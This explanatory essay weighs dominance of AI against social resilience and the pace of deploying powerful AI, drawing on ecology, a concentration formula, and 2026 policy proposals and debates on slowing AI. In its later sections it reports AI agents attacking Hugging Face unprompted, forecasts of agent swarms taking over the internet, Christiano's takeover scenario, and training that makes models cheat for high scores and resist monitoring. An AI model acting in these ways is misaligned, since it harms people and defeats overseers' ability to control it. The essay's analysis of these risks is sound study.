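# Concentrated capability, system resilience and the pace of deploying powerful AI

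## What dominance, resilience and pace mean

Ecologists, economists and engineers have long studied systems in which one part comes to outweigh the rest, such as a forest with one main tree species or a power grid with one very large plant. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem for society. If one kind of agent becomes far more capable than everything around it, society may become easier to break, and the speed of the change may matter. One argument is that a very dominant agent displaces the variety and backups that absorb shocks, so people should introduce powerful AI gradually. The main terms in this argument must be defined before it can be judged, because most of them have more than one common meaning.

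### Two senses of resilience

Resilience is a system's ability to absorb a shock and keep, or recover, its main functions. This definition covers two properties that ecologists treated as one until Holling (1973) distinguished them in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*. He used "stability" to mean a system's ability to return to its old state after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He used "resilience" to mean the amount of change a system can take and still persist with the same relationships among its parts.

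A system can be resilient without being stable, and the reverse. The spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare in between. Each outbreak destroys much of the mature balsam fir. Because fir tends to crowd out spruce and birch between outbreaks, this gives those trees room again and preserves the mix of species. Holling called the forest highly unstable and, because of that instability, enormously resilient. The Great Lakes fisheries were stable but much less resilient. Fishermen took around six million pounds of lake trout a year from Lake Michigan between 1898 and 1940. Catches then rose for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout was nearly gone. The trigger seems to have been the sea lamprey, a foreign predator that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built, though there were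 very few lampreys at the time. On Holling's reading, decades of heavy fishing had already reduced the trout's resilience without any obvious sign of trouble, and some other shock would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come.

More than twenty years later, Holling (1996) named the two properties in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* and illustrated them with a ball in a bowl. Engineering resilience is how well the ball resists a push and how quickly it rolls back to the bottom. Ecological resilience is how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the rim and into another bowl. The bowl can also change shape over time, so that a smaller push sends the ball over the rim, even though the ball sits just as still at the bottom as before.

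His example of this is the dry grassland of eastern and southern Africa, where deep-rooted grasses that survive drought grow alongside more productive grasses that do not. Wild herds graze in intense bursts, which set back the productive grasses often enough for both groups to last. When ranchers instead stock cattle at a steady, moderate level, the productive grasses outcompete the deep-rooted ones. The land yields more for a while, but then woody shrubs take over after a drought that the old mixture would have survived.

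The argument about AI is mainly concerned with a shock large enough to push a society over the rim. A society that recovers from every small outage within hours may still have lost its ability to survive a large one, and a long record of smooth running is poor evidence of whether it has. Slowness alone doesn't protect a society either, since the fishermen and the ranchers wore resilience down over many years.

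A system can lose resilience in one respect and still do very well. Holling gave the example of warm-blooded animals. Land animals without internal heating can survive body temperatures across a range of about 40 degrees Celsius. Birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly, can survive a range of only about 20 degrees, yet they flourish. Any claim that something "reduces resilience" therefore has to specify which function is threatened and by which shock.

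### Dominance, backups and variety

Dominance means that one component holds a very large share of a system's activity, resources or capability. If one supermarket sells 70 per cent of a town's food and nine small shops sell the rest, the supermarket dominates, even though it still has rivals and answers to the town council. Dominance comes in degrees, and a component can dominate while falling well short of being a singleton. A singleton is the extreme case, a single decision-maker at the highest level with no rival able to resist it.

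Redundancy means that several components can do the same job, so that if one fails, the others can cover for it. A house with two electric heaters has redundancy because if one burns out, the other keeps the room warm. But a power cut would stop both heaters. This is a correlated failure, in which components fail at the same time because of a shared cause or weakness. Replacing one of the heaters with a wood stove would add response diversity, meaning that the components do the same job but react differently to the same shock. A system made up mostly of copies or near-copies of one design is called a monoculture.

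The term response diversity comes from *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues, 2003), which applied it to species that contribute to the same function in an ecosystem. *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy* (Walker, Crépin and colleagues) extended it to any complex system, and opened with the example of the *Ever Given*, a container ship that ran aground in March 2021 and blocked the Suez Canal for six days. A wider canal would help against another grounding but not against a war or a political closure. Larger stocks of goods at the receiving end or a railway across Asia would help against all three.

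The concept of response diversity is less settled than these examples may suggest. Ross, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-led priorities for a response diversity research agenda in ecology*, surveyed 69 researchers who work on it, and 55 per cent said it has no widely accepted definition. Some of those who commented further described the problem as "response to what?" This question matters in the heater example because the stove helps during a power cut but not when the chimney is blocked.

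A system can also be varied at one level and uniform at another. Walker and colleagues recount that before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, individual banks diversified their holdings to protect themselves, but many used similar risk models, so the banks grew more alike as a group. Variety also costs money. The stove stands idle most of the winter, and a household that never has a power cut has bought it for nothing. Walker and colleagues add a harder limit from control theory. Tuning a system to withstand one class of disturbance makes it more fragile to another, so no design removes fragility altogether.

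### How much uneven shares matter

A short formula shows how dominance and correlation work together. Suppose that each grocer's deliveries fluctuate around their normal level with the same variance s², so that s, the standard deviation, is the typical size of a swing. Suppose also that the deliveries of any two grocers have correlation r, which is 0 when they vary independently and 1 when they rise and fall in step. Grocer i supplies a share pᵢ of the town's food. The variance of the town's whole supply is then

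Σ pᵢ² s² + Σ pᵢ pⱼ r s²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different grocers, each pair counted in both orders. Write H for the sum of the squared shares. This is the concentration index, which is 1 for a single component and 0.1 for ten equal ones. Because the shares add up to 1, the products pᵢpⱼ in the second sum add up to 1 − H, and the whole expression simplifies to

variance of the total = s²[r + (1 − r)H].

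The standard deviation is the square root of this.

| Grocers in the town | H | Standard deviation, r = 0 | Standard deviation, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with equal shares | 0.10 | 0.32s | 0.80s |
| One with 70%, nine sharing the rest | 0.50 | 0.71s | 0.89s |
| One alone | 1.00 | 1.00s | 1.00s |

When the grocers have separate suppliers (r = 0), the rise of the supermarket more than doubles the swings, leaving the town no better off than if it had two shops of equal size. Having several shops reduces the swings even though no shop gains when another loses, because the squares of the shares add up to less than one, so independent swings partly cancel. This is a standard point in Wharton teaching notes on investment. If the ten grocers instead buy most of their goods from the same wholesaler, so that r is 0.6, the swings are 0.80s with ten equal shops and 0.89s in the dominated market.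 Splitting up the supermarket would then achieve little, and even a thousand tiny shops could not bring the figure below 0.77s, because the first r in the formula stays the same whatever the shares are.

The discussion so far concerns the size of fluctuations, which is part of what Holling called stability. To connect it to resilience, we need to add a breaking point. Suppose that s is 30 per cent of normal deliveries, that swings follow a bell curve, and that the town goes hungry in any week when supply drops below half. If suppliers are independent, the town goes hungry less than once in ten million weeks with ten equal shops, and about once in 110 weeks with the dominated market. If the correlation r is 0.6, it goes hungry about one week in 54 with equal shops and one in 32 with the dominated market. Real disasters are more common than a bell curve allows, so the one-in-ten-million figure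 is unreliable. But the comparison shows how much the safety of equal shares depends on the shops not failing together.

The formula also assumes that the dominant component is as variable as the others, which is a large assumption. If the supermarket's deliveries have a standard deviation of only 0.3s, while each small shop's still have one of s and vary independently, the standard deviation for the whole town is 0.23s. Ten equal shops, including the steady one, would give 0.30s, so dominance by a reliable component makes the system steadier. Thibaut, Connolly and He (2012), in *Understanding diversity–stability relationships*, worked out the general case for communities of species. The variability of the total is the average of the species' own variability, weighted by abundance, times a factor for how closely they move together. An abundant species therefore counts for more, whether it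 is steady or erratic, and Ross and colleagues note that an unstable dominant species can outweigh the benefit of variety among the rest.

Much therefore depends on whether powerful AI resembles the steady supermarket or the shaky one. Holling's worry applies even to the steady one, because a supplier that varies little from day to day may still fail completely under a shock that is not in its record.

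The formula also omits cascades, in which one failure causes the next. The correlation r measures only how closely components move together. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of power cuts that take down the internet, causing further power cuts. In a tightly linked system, damage to a small component can therefore do far more harm than its share pᵢ suggests.

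### Three things called concentration

In discussions of AI, "concentration" can refer to the gap between what AI systems and people can do, the market share of a few firms, or how similar the models are to one another. These three can change independently, and they enter the calculation at different points.

Market share is the most straightforward, since H measures it when the components are firms. The similarity of models is reflected in r. Many AI products rest on foundation models, large general-purpose models that other developers adapt to particular uses. Kolt and colleagues explain that this is efficient because a model that is expensive to train is cheap to reuse, but a small defect in the model can spread to every product that depends on it. They add that different models with similar architecture can share a weakness to the same kind of attack, so models from two suppliers may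 not fail independently.

The gap between AI and people also determines who can serve as a backup. If software reads a hospital's scans somewhat better than the radiologists do, they can take over when it fails, with some loss of quality. But if it does work that no human could do, nobody can take over, however many radiologists the hospital employs. The system then has fewer components than the staff list suggests, and the AI's share of what remains is larger.

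Ten firms with equal shares may all build on one freely available model. H is then 0.1 if counted by firm and 1 if counted by model. A single firm could also run several systems of quite different design. AI could be far more capable than people even in a world with dozens of competing firms. A remedy for one of these problems may therefore not fix the others. A regulator who breaks up a dominant AI company lowers its market share, but if the successors all start with copies of the old company's model, their failures stay as correlated as before, and the gap between AI and people does not change.

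### Three paces

"Slowing AI down" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to three different paces. The pace of development is how fast capability grows inside the laboratories. The pace of release is how soon and how widely developers make a finished capability available. The pace of diffusion is how fast people and organisations adopt it once it is released. Kolt and colleagues connect diffusion most directly with systemic danger, since rapid adoption multiplies the places where a rare, very large failure could start.

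One pace can fall while another rises. If a laboratory withholds a finished model from the public for a year but its own researchers use it to build a successor, release slows while development speeds up. If governments halt the training of new models, development stops, but diffusion may well accelerate because firms that had been waiting for the next version adopt the current one. Diffusion can also jump without a new release, when a company switches on an existing model inside software that millions of people already have.

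Slow release also makes each step larger. Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every six months. A developer that releases every six months gives the public a doubling each time, while one that releases every two years gives it a sixteenfold jump, even though the pace of development is the same. Unused potential that builds up during a delay and may come out in one jump when the delay ends is called an overhang. One way to make the steps smaller is staged release, in which the developer gives a new capability to a limited group first and widens access later.

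On its face, a call for gradual deployment applies to release and diffusion, but not to development unless its advocates ask for a slowdown there too. If a laboratory continues development while delaying release, the gap widens between what it has and what everyone else can use.

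## The case for deploying powerful AI gradually

People who want powerful AI to arrive gradually give different reasons. Some worry that society will lose its backups, some that governments decide too slowly, and some that developers cannot yet control what they build. The argument about resilience combines these worries into four premises:

1. A dominant component removes variety and backups from the system it joins.
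2. The rest of the system adapts only at a limited speed.
3. Fast AI progress creates dominance before the rest has adapted.
4. Slowing down gives people time, and they will use it to adapt.

Therefore, people should introduce powerful AI gradually.

The conclusion also assumes that the resilience gained outweighs the harm from delay. Patients may die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has based an argument about timing on such deaths. Any of the four premises could also be false.

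Suppose a tax office lets an AI system assess every return. If the office dismisses the clerks who used to do the work, it loses its backup. If it keeps the clerks and has them practise regularly, the AI still dominates but the backup survives, so premise 1 is false in this case. The office would also lose little by replacing the clerks if they had all been following the same faulty manual, because their mistakes were already correlated.

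Premise 2 is false if AI speeds up adaptation as much as it speeds up everything else. Suppose a country needs three years to write and apply rules for a given level of AI. If capability on some measure doubles every two years, AI will be 2.8 times as capable by the time the rules apply. If it doubles every year, AI will be 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every six months, 64 times. The factor is 2^(*a*/*d*), where *a* is the time needed to adapt and *d* is the doubling time. Slowing AI down lowers the factor by making *d* longer. But if faster AI also lets officials draft, test and apply rules faster, *a* shrinks along with *d*. If both shrink in the same proportion, the factor stays the same, and slowing AI down would not help.

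Premise 3 holds only if people use the new capability. If tax offices take ten years to install the software, the clerks have ten years to prepare, however fast AI research moves. Fast progress by many rival companies would not produce one dominant company, but it could still leave people far behind AI.

Premise 4 is false if only the careful developers slow down, if an overhang undoes the delay, or if people let the time pass unused, as the fishermen of Lake Michigan did.

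### Variety as a condition of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, draw directly on ecology and finance. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires the power to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough variety in responses; and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it if these capacities are disrupted enough.

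The requirement of variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. His law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a system can keep to its goal only if its responses match the range of disturbances it meets. Chin and colleagues illustrate it with a heated room. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks capacity. A powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year also fails, because it reacts too late. Volume can overwhelm a system too, as when an office that can answer any one request for information misses its legal deadline because a thousand arrive together. On this account, slow adaptation is therefore a shortage of variety, which ties premise 2 closely to premise 1.

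The case for gradual deployment also draws on the distinction between what a system can do and what it will do. A powerful heater is no use in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, if the tax office keeps its clerks but forbids them to overrule the software, they can't serve as a backup.

Chin and colleagues then apply the idea to humanity. They argue that civilisation has been resilient because it consists of many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. They compare this with response diversity in ecosystems, which Yachi and Loreau described in 1999 as a kind of insurance. They contrast it with financial networks, citing Haldane and May's 2011 account of how sameness makes those networks fragile. When many people make decisions, they make different mistakes, but Chin and colleagues expect the same mistakes to appear everywhere at once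 if people hand those decisions to a few similar models with overlapping training data.

Their evidence that this is happening is weaker than the analogy. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for businesses' direct access to large language models by late 2025. Even if the three had equal shares, the concentration index H would be about 0.26, roughly the value for four equal suppliers. The market is concentrated, but the estimate does not measure how much human work the models have replaced or how similar the three companies' models are. They also cite a series of failures in Amazon's online shop in March 2026, after the company made its own AI coding tool mandatory for most of its engineers and cut many corporate jobs. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

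They propose more competition, help for newcomers, and duties that grow with a company's importance to society, but they don't conclude that AI should come more slowly. The duties are modeled on the international rules for very large banks. Regulators sort these banks into five groups by importance and require more capital in each higher group. They keep the top group empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. One can therefore fully accept premise 1 and argue for more suppliers rather than slower deployment.

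The paper recommends moving slowly on one matter, the setting of humanity's goals. It argues that if AI is to influence these goals, people should change them gradually, with enough time to check that the new ones do good. Critics fault the United Nations for being slow, but that slowness may be an advantage here.

### Institutions at ten times the speed

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, give the fullest defence of Premise 2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI "workers" grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If the trends last until AI does as much research as people do, total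 research effort will then grow at close to the AI rate. The researchers expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the history of 1925–2025 running ten times as fast. In that version, the first test of an atomic bomb comes some 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

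If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen in less time. But people still need time to think, talk and learn, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. The researchers therefore describe a second scenario, in which technology changes as much as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

These examples illustrate the problem but do not measure it. Robert Kennedy's remark is one participant's judgement about one crisis, and real officials in an accelerated world would have AI advisers. The researchers grant that such advisers might help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional timetables to slow decisions, so *a* would shrink more slowly than *d*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, makes the same point in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) with Treebeard,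 the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

The Forethought researchers conclude that people should prepare now, but they do not claim that faster progress is worse than progress at the usual pace. They want data centres spread across democratic countries, many parties with access to the best AI, and AI tools for negotiation and public decisions. They also want governments to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using AI. Most of these measures would speed up adaptation without changing the pace of AI progress. Their argument supports a slowdown only if the preparations would otherwise come too late.

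### From small releases to slower development

In 2023, "gradual" deployment mostly meant something milder than it does now. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one because it lets people, policymakers and institutions understand the technology and adjust to it while the stakes are low. Its method was iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of ever more capable systems and learning from how people use them. It also favoured an early start followed by slow progress, partly to limit the overhang of spare computing power. Iterative deployment keeps the steps between releases small but doesn't limit how quickly a laboratory takes them.

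By 2026 the debate had moved to the pace of development, mainly because AI had begun to help build its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its engineers on average shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The company warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors by themselves, might increase the risk that people lose control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company also called on developers to agree in advance on a way to slow down or stop, and to check one another.

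A month later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement is chiefly about AI that people can no longer understand or control, but some signatories' personal comments come closer to the resilience argument. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wrote that society benefits from AI only if it understands how large numbers of people use the technology together, and that this understanding takes time.

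In September Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down, for two reasons. AI-driven AI research had greatly sped up progress since about the summer, and in July AI agents under test at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. This is one executive's forecast, though he has an unusually close view of the technology.

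The essay contains the most explicit defence of premise 4. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time. The models of that period could not deceive or attack in any significant way, so studying them for such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave, so researchers now have something to study. He argues that the danger would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers even a year or two and they spent it on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time: more careful operations, more testing, and research into what happens inside the models.

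Nearly all of this work takes place inside the laboratories. Amodei adds that the public needs time to deliberate, but he says much less about how hospitals, courts or tax offices would use an extra year. The slowdown he proposes could make AI safer without leaving the rest of society any better prepared to do without it.

He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed on by companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets others check what the company does but does not slow it down, and that slowing down depends on rivals and governments. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*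 that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, while President Trump refused a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. The United States and China did later set up a hotline for AI incidents.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the proposal into an outline for legislation on 30 November. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises his five principles:

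- Companies assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies meet set safety standards before they advance their models further.

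The waiting period is the only one of the five that directly limits speed, and Amodei says it is meant to keep people involved in AI development. It is much shorter than the year or two he hoped for in September. Even if every wait added a full 90 days to the schedule, a company would need about four generations of models to accumulate a year's delay. Most of any longer delay would have to come from models that fail their tests or fall short of the standards. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

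Paul Christiano gave the most alarming version of the case in his Hinton Lectures that November. Christiano co-invented a standard method for training AI on people's judgements of its answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. He described a possible takeover in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. He put the chance of this at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that this number was a subjective opinion that no model or past record supports.

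Christiano argues that developers may need to slow down or stop because current training produces systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and the known remedies only partly work. His concern is mainly alignment rather than the loss of backups. If someone found a reliable method of alignment, most of his reason for delay would go away, but the tax office would still lack the clerks it needs as a backup.

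### A limit on the gap itself

OpenAI's proposal does address the clerks' problem. *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November 2026, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. OpenAI would keep these limits even for perfectly aligned AI, arguing that something vastly beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control.

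This makes the difference in capability a danger in itself. Even an AI as dependable as the steady supermarket has no backup if nobody can follow what it does, and nobody may notice when it goes wrong. One objection is that a perfectly aligned AI would explain itself, accept correction and keep people in practice, because that is what they want from it. One answer is that people couldn't confirm that the AI was perfectly aligned. OpenAI also values human agency in itself, so a world that runs well without people's decisions would still be a loss.

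OpenAI proposes limiting how far the best AI's capability exceeds people's, rather than limiting AI capability itself. The limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Even under an unchanged limit, AI could become more capable if people did too. Training, education and better tools would then serve part of the purpose that a slowdown serves in Amodei's plan.

Under a second principle, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive level of capability. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to be monitorability, or how well people can keep watch on a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The rule would set no timetable, so a company could advance as quickly as it met the conditions but would have to stop if it could not meet them.

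To place the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, and the text has N of them, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it always gives the right word a probability of one in ten, and 2 if it always gives it one in two, so lower is better. Perplexity can compare two models on the same text if both divide it up in the same way. It is a poor measure of the gap between AI and people, because guesses at the next word do not show how well a person understands a plan or a proof. A limit relative to people would need another measure for the human side, such as whether experts can check the AI's work, and OpenAI has not proposed one.

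It also has not given a number for any threshold or said who would enforce the limits. It says "society must answer" the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence. As evidence that it is serious, it cites its pause in September and its decision to publish its perplexity results, both of which it says weaken its competitive position. It wants many companies to succeed rather than one. The plan thus addresses the gap between AI and human intelligence and the division of the market, but not how similar the models are to each other.

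### Building what one warns of

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep building the systems they describe as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises this point in criticizing Amodei's second essay. Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "Race to the Top," in which the company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to win staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run this other race, which pushes its rivals to hurry in both. He believes even the best current practices fall far short, in which case spreading them wouldn't justify the added speed. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't. Mowshowitz still strongly supports several of the proposals, including independent audits of companies' risk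 reports.

After Anthropic called for a brake in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa questioned its motive, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" and that a slowdown was impossible in any case. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks slowing down is too little and has proposed a law with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams.

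Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even as it gains more influence over its rivals. But he argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, that authoritarian states must not get there first, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

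The charge of inconsistency does not affect the first three premises, which are true or false whatever Anthropic does. It is relevant to premise 4, because time gained by one company is worth little if its rivals carry on. Competitive pressure also makes motives hard to judge from outside, because a company that wanted a joint slowdown but could not get one might behave much like a company that did not want one. Mowshowitz therefore asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, he disagrees with those who want to stop about what governments can agree on and enforce. If he would not, they disagree about whether developers can make AI safe while they continue to build it, and about how much its benefits are worth.

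## The case for moving fast

People who want powerful AI soon can accept that a dominant technology weakens society, and even that institutions adapt slowly. They oppose delay because they think it does more harm than moving fast. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that more capable AI might help cure. Delay may also prolong other dangers, or lead to a sudden jump in capability later that makes the arrival of powerful AI worse.

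### The patient and the operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the most detailed argument from lives lost. Bostrom, long a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction, compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. A patient with diseased coronary arteries runs a small daily risk of dying that accumulates over time. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but a patient who survives gains many years. Whether and when to operate depends on how fast the disease is advancing and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

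Bostrom judges outcomes only by how they affect people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting stance. On this stance, human extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. An impersonal stance would also count the people who might be born later.

His first calculation is short. An average person has about 40 years left to live. Suppose superintelligence led to medicine that held everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability x and otherwise succeed, a launch raises life expectancy when

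(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Almost all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the 40 that people have now, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

The calculation compares launching now with never launching, and nobody has to choose between those two. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let c be the chance of catastrophe at launch, and let research reduce it at a yearly rate k. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in c saves more expected years of life than people lose by dying in the meantime. On Bostrom's equations, the two balance when

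c = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent. People should then wait until the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, and launch immediately if it is already lower. Bostrom's results for a range of cases include these:

| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
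|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research makes steady but unspectacular progress. If research achieves nothing, waiting loses lives for no benefit, and if research is very fast, the work is done soon enough that a long wait is unnecessary.

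Bostrom then adds three assumptions about how people value their lives, and each changes the best time to launch. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth a year, the best wait in the table is eight months. If people care 3 per cent less about each year further into the future, the best wait grows to 2.6 years, because a very long life then counts for less. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, they should launch immediately. If they are also cautious, as most people would be if offered a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, the best wait is 1.1 years. People differ on all three, so those who agree about the risk could still disagree about when to launch.

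### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model has assumed that safety research advances at a constant speed. Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could then test and alter the real system, and use it to help with the research, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. In his main examples, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three and a half months after such a system exists, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. At those rates, sixteen months of work on the finished system would remove about 48 per cent of the risk, while five years of earlier research at 5 per cent a year would remove only 23 per cent.

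On these assumptions, extra time is most useful just after developers reach the capability. Suppose they would normally take five years to reach it and the starting risk is 20 per cent. Someone who could set the pace freely would reach it as soon as possible, pause for about sixteen months and launch almost four years ahead of schedule. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, the same person would launch about two years behind schedule.

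Bostrom sums up the lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a short delay in release. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the timing and a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The burst of safety progress is an assumption, and nobody has measured these rates. The model also leaves out the damage an AI system can do before launch, since it places all the danger at the launch itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested.

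It is also unclear who would carry out the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. That kind of pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, and many of the pauses he calculates last more than a year. A longer pause would need an agreement among rivals or a government order, and he warns that such an order could push the work into military projects or become a permanent ban.

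### Whose lives count

Much of the criticism concerns what the calculation leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped found the view that the distant future matters enormously. Häggström is one of the existing people the new model is meant to serve, but it does not account for his concern for future generations.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told one critic, Jan Kulveit, that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He sees it as one possible component of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it useful to work out what each component implies. Oliver Habryka still objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a faint chance of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out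 long ago. Bostrom later observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

A second omission is the possibility that some outcomes are worse than death. Another participant in the discussion feared that powerful people would make AI obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

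A small change to Bostrom's first calculation shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose people think a catastrophe would cost a further L years of good life for each person now living, either because it prevents future lives or because it brings great suffering. The highest acceptable risk is then

1,360 / (1,400 + L).

This is the familiar 97 per cent if L is zero. It falls to 49 per cent if L is 1,400, to 9 per cent if L is 14,000 and to 1 per cent if L is 140,000. Someone who gives each future life little weight could still arrive at a very large L, because there may be so many such lives.

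The gains and risks also fall unevenly among people alive today. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on the whole they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice require, the best launch date is earlier. This is a serious point against treating delay as the cautious choice for everyone, but it depends on the poor actually receiving the new medicine. Bostrom leaves aside how the benefits would depend on who builds superintelligence and how they build it, which are the questions behind the fear of servitude.

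Häggström's deepest objection is that most of humanity would have no say in a launch, whereas a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also guesses, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

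When Kulveit objected that the comparison left out the patient's own wishes, Bostrom replied that one can study the trade-offs of an operation to inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. This reply justifies the study but does not settle who may act on the results. A defender of speed could add that delay also lacks consent, because the people who will die during a pause have not agreed to it. A worldwide vote could settle both objections, but nobody has a way to hold one.

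### Dangers that continue during a delay

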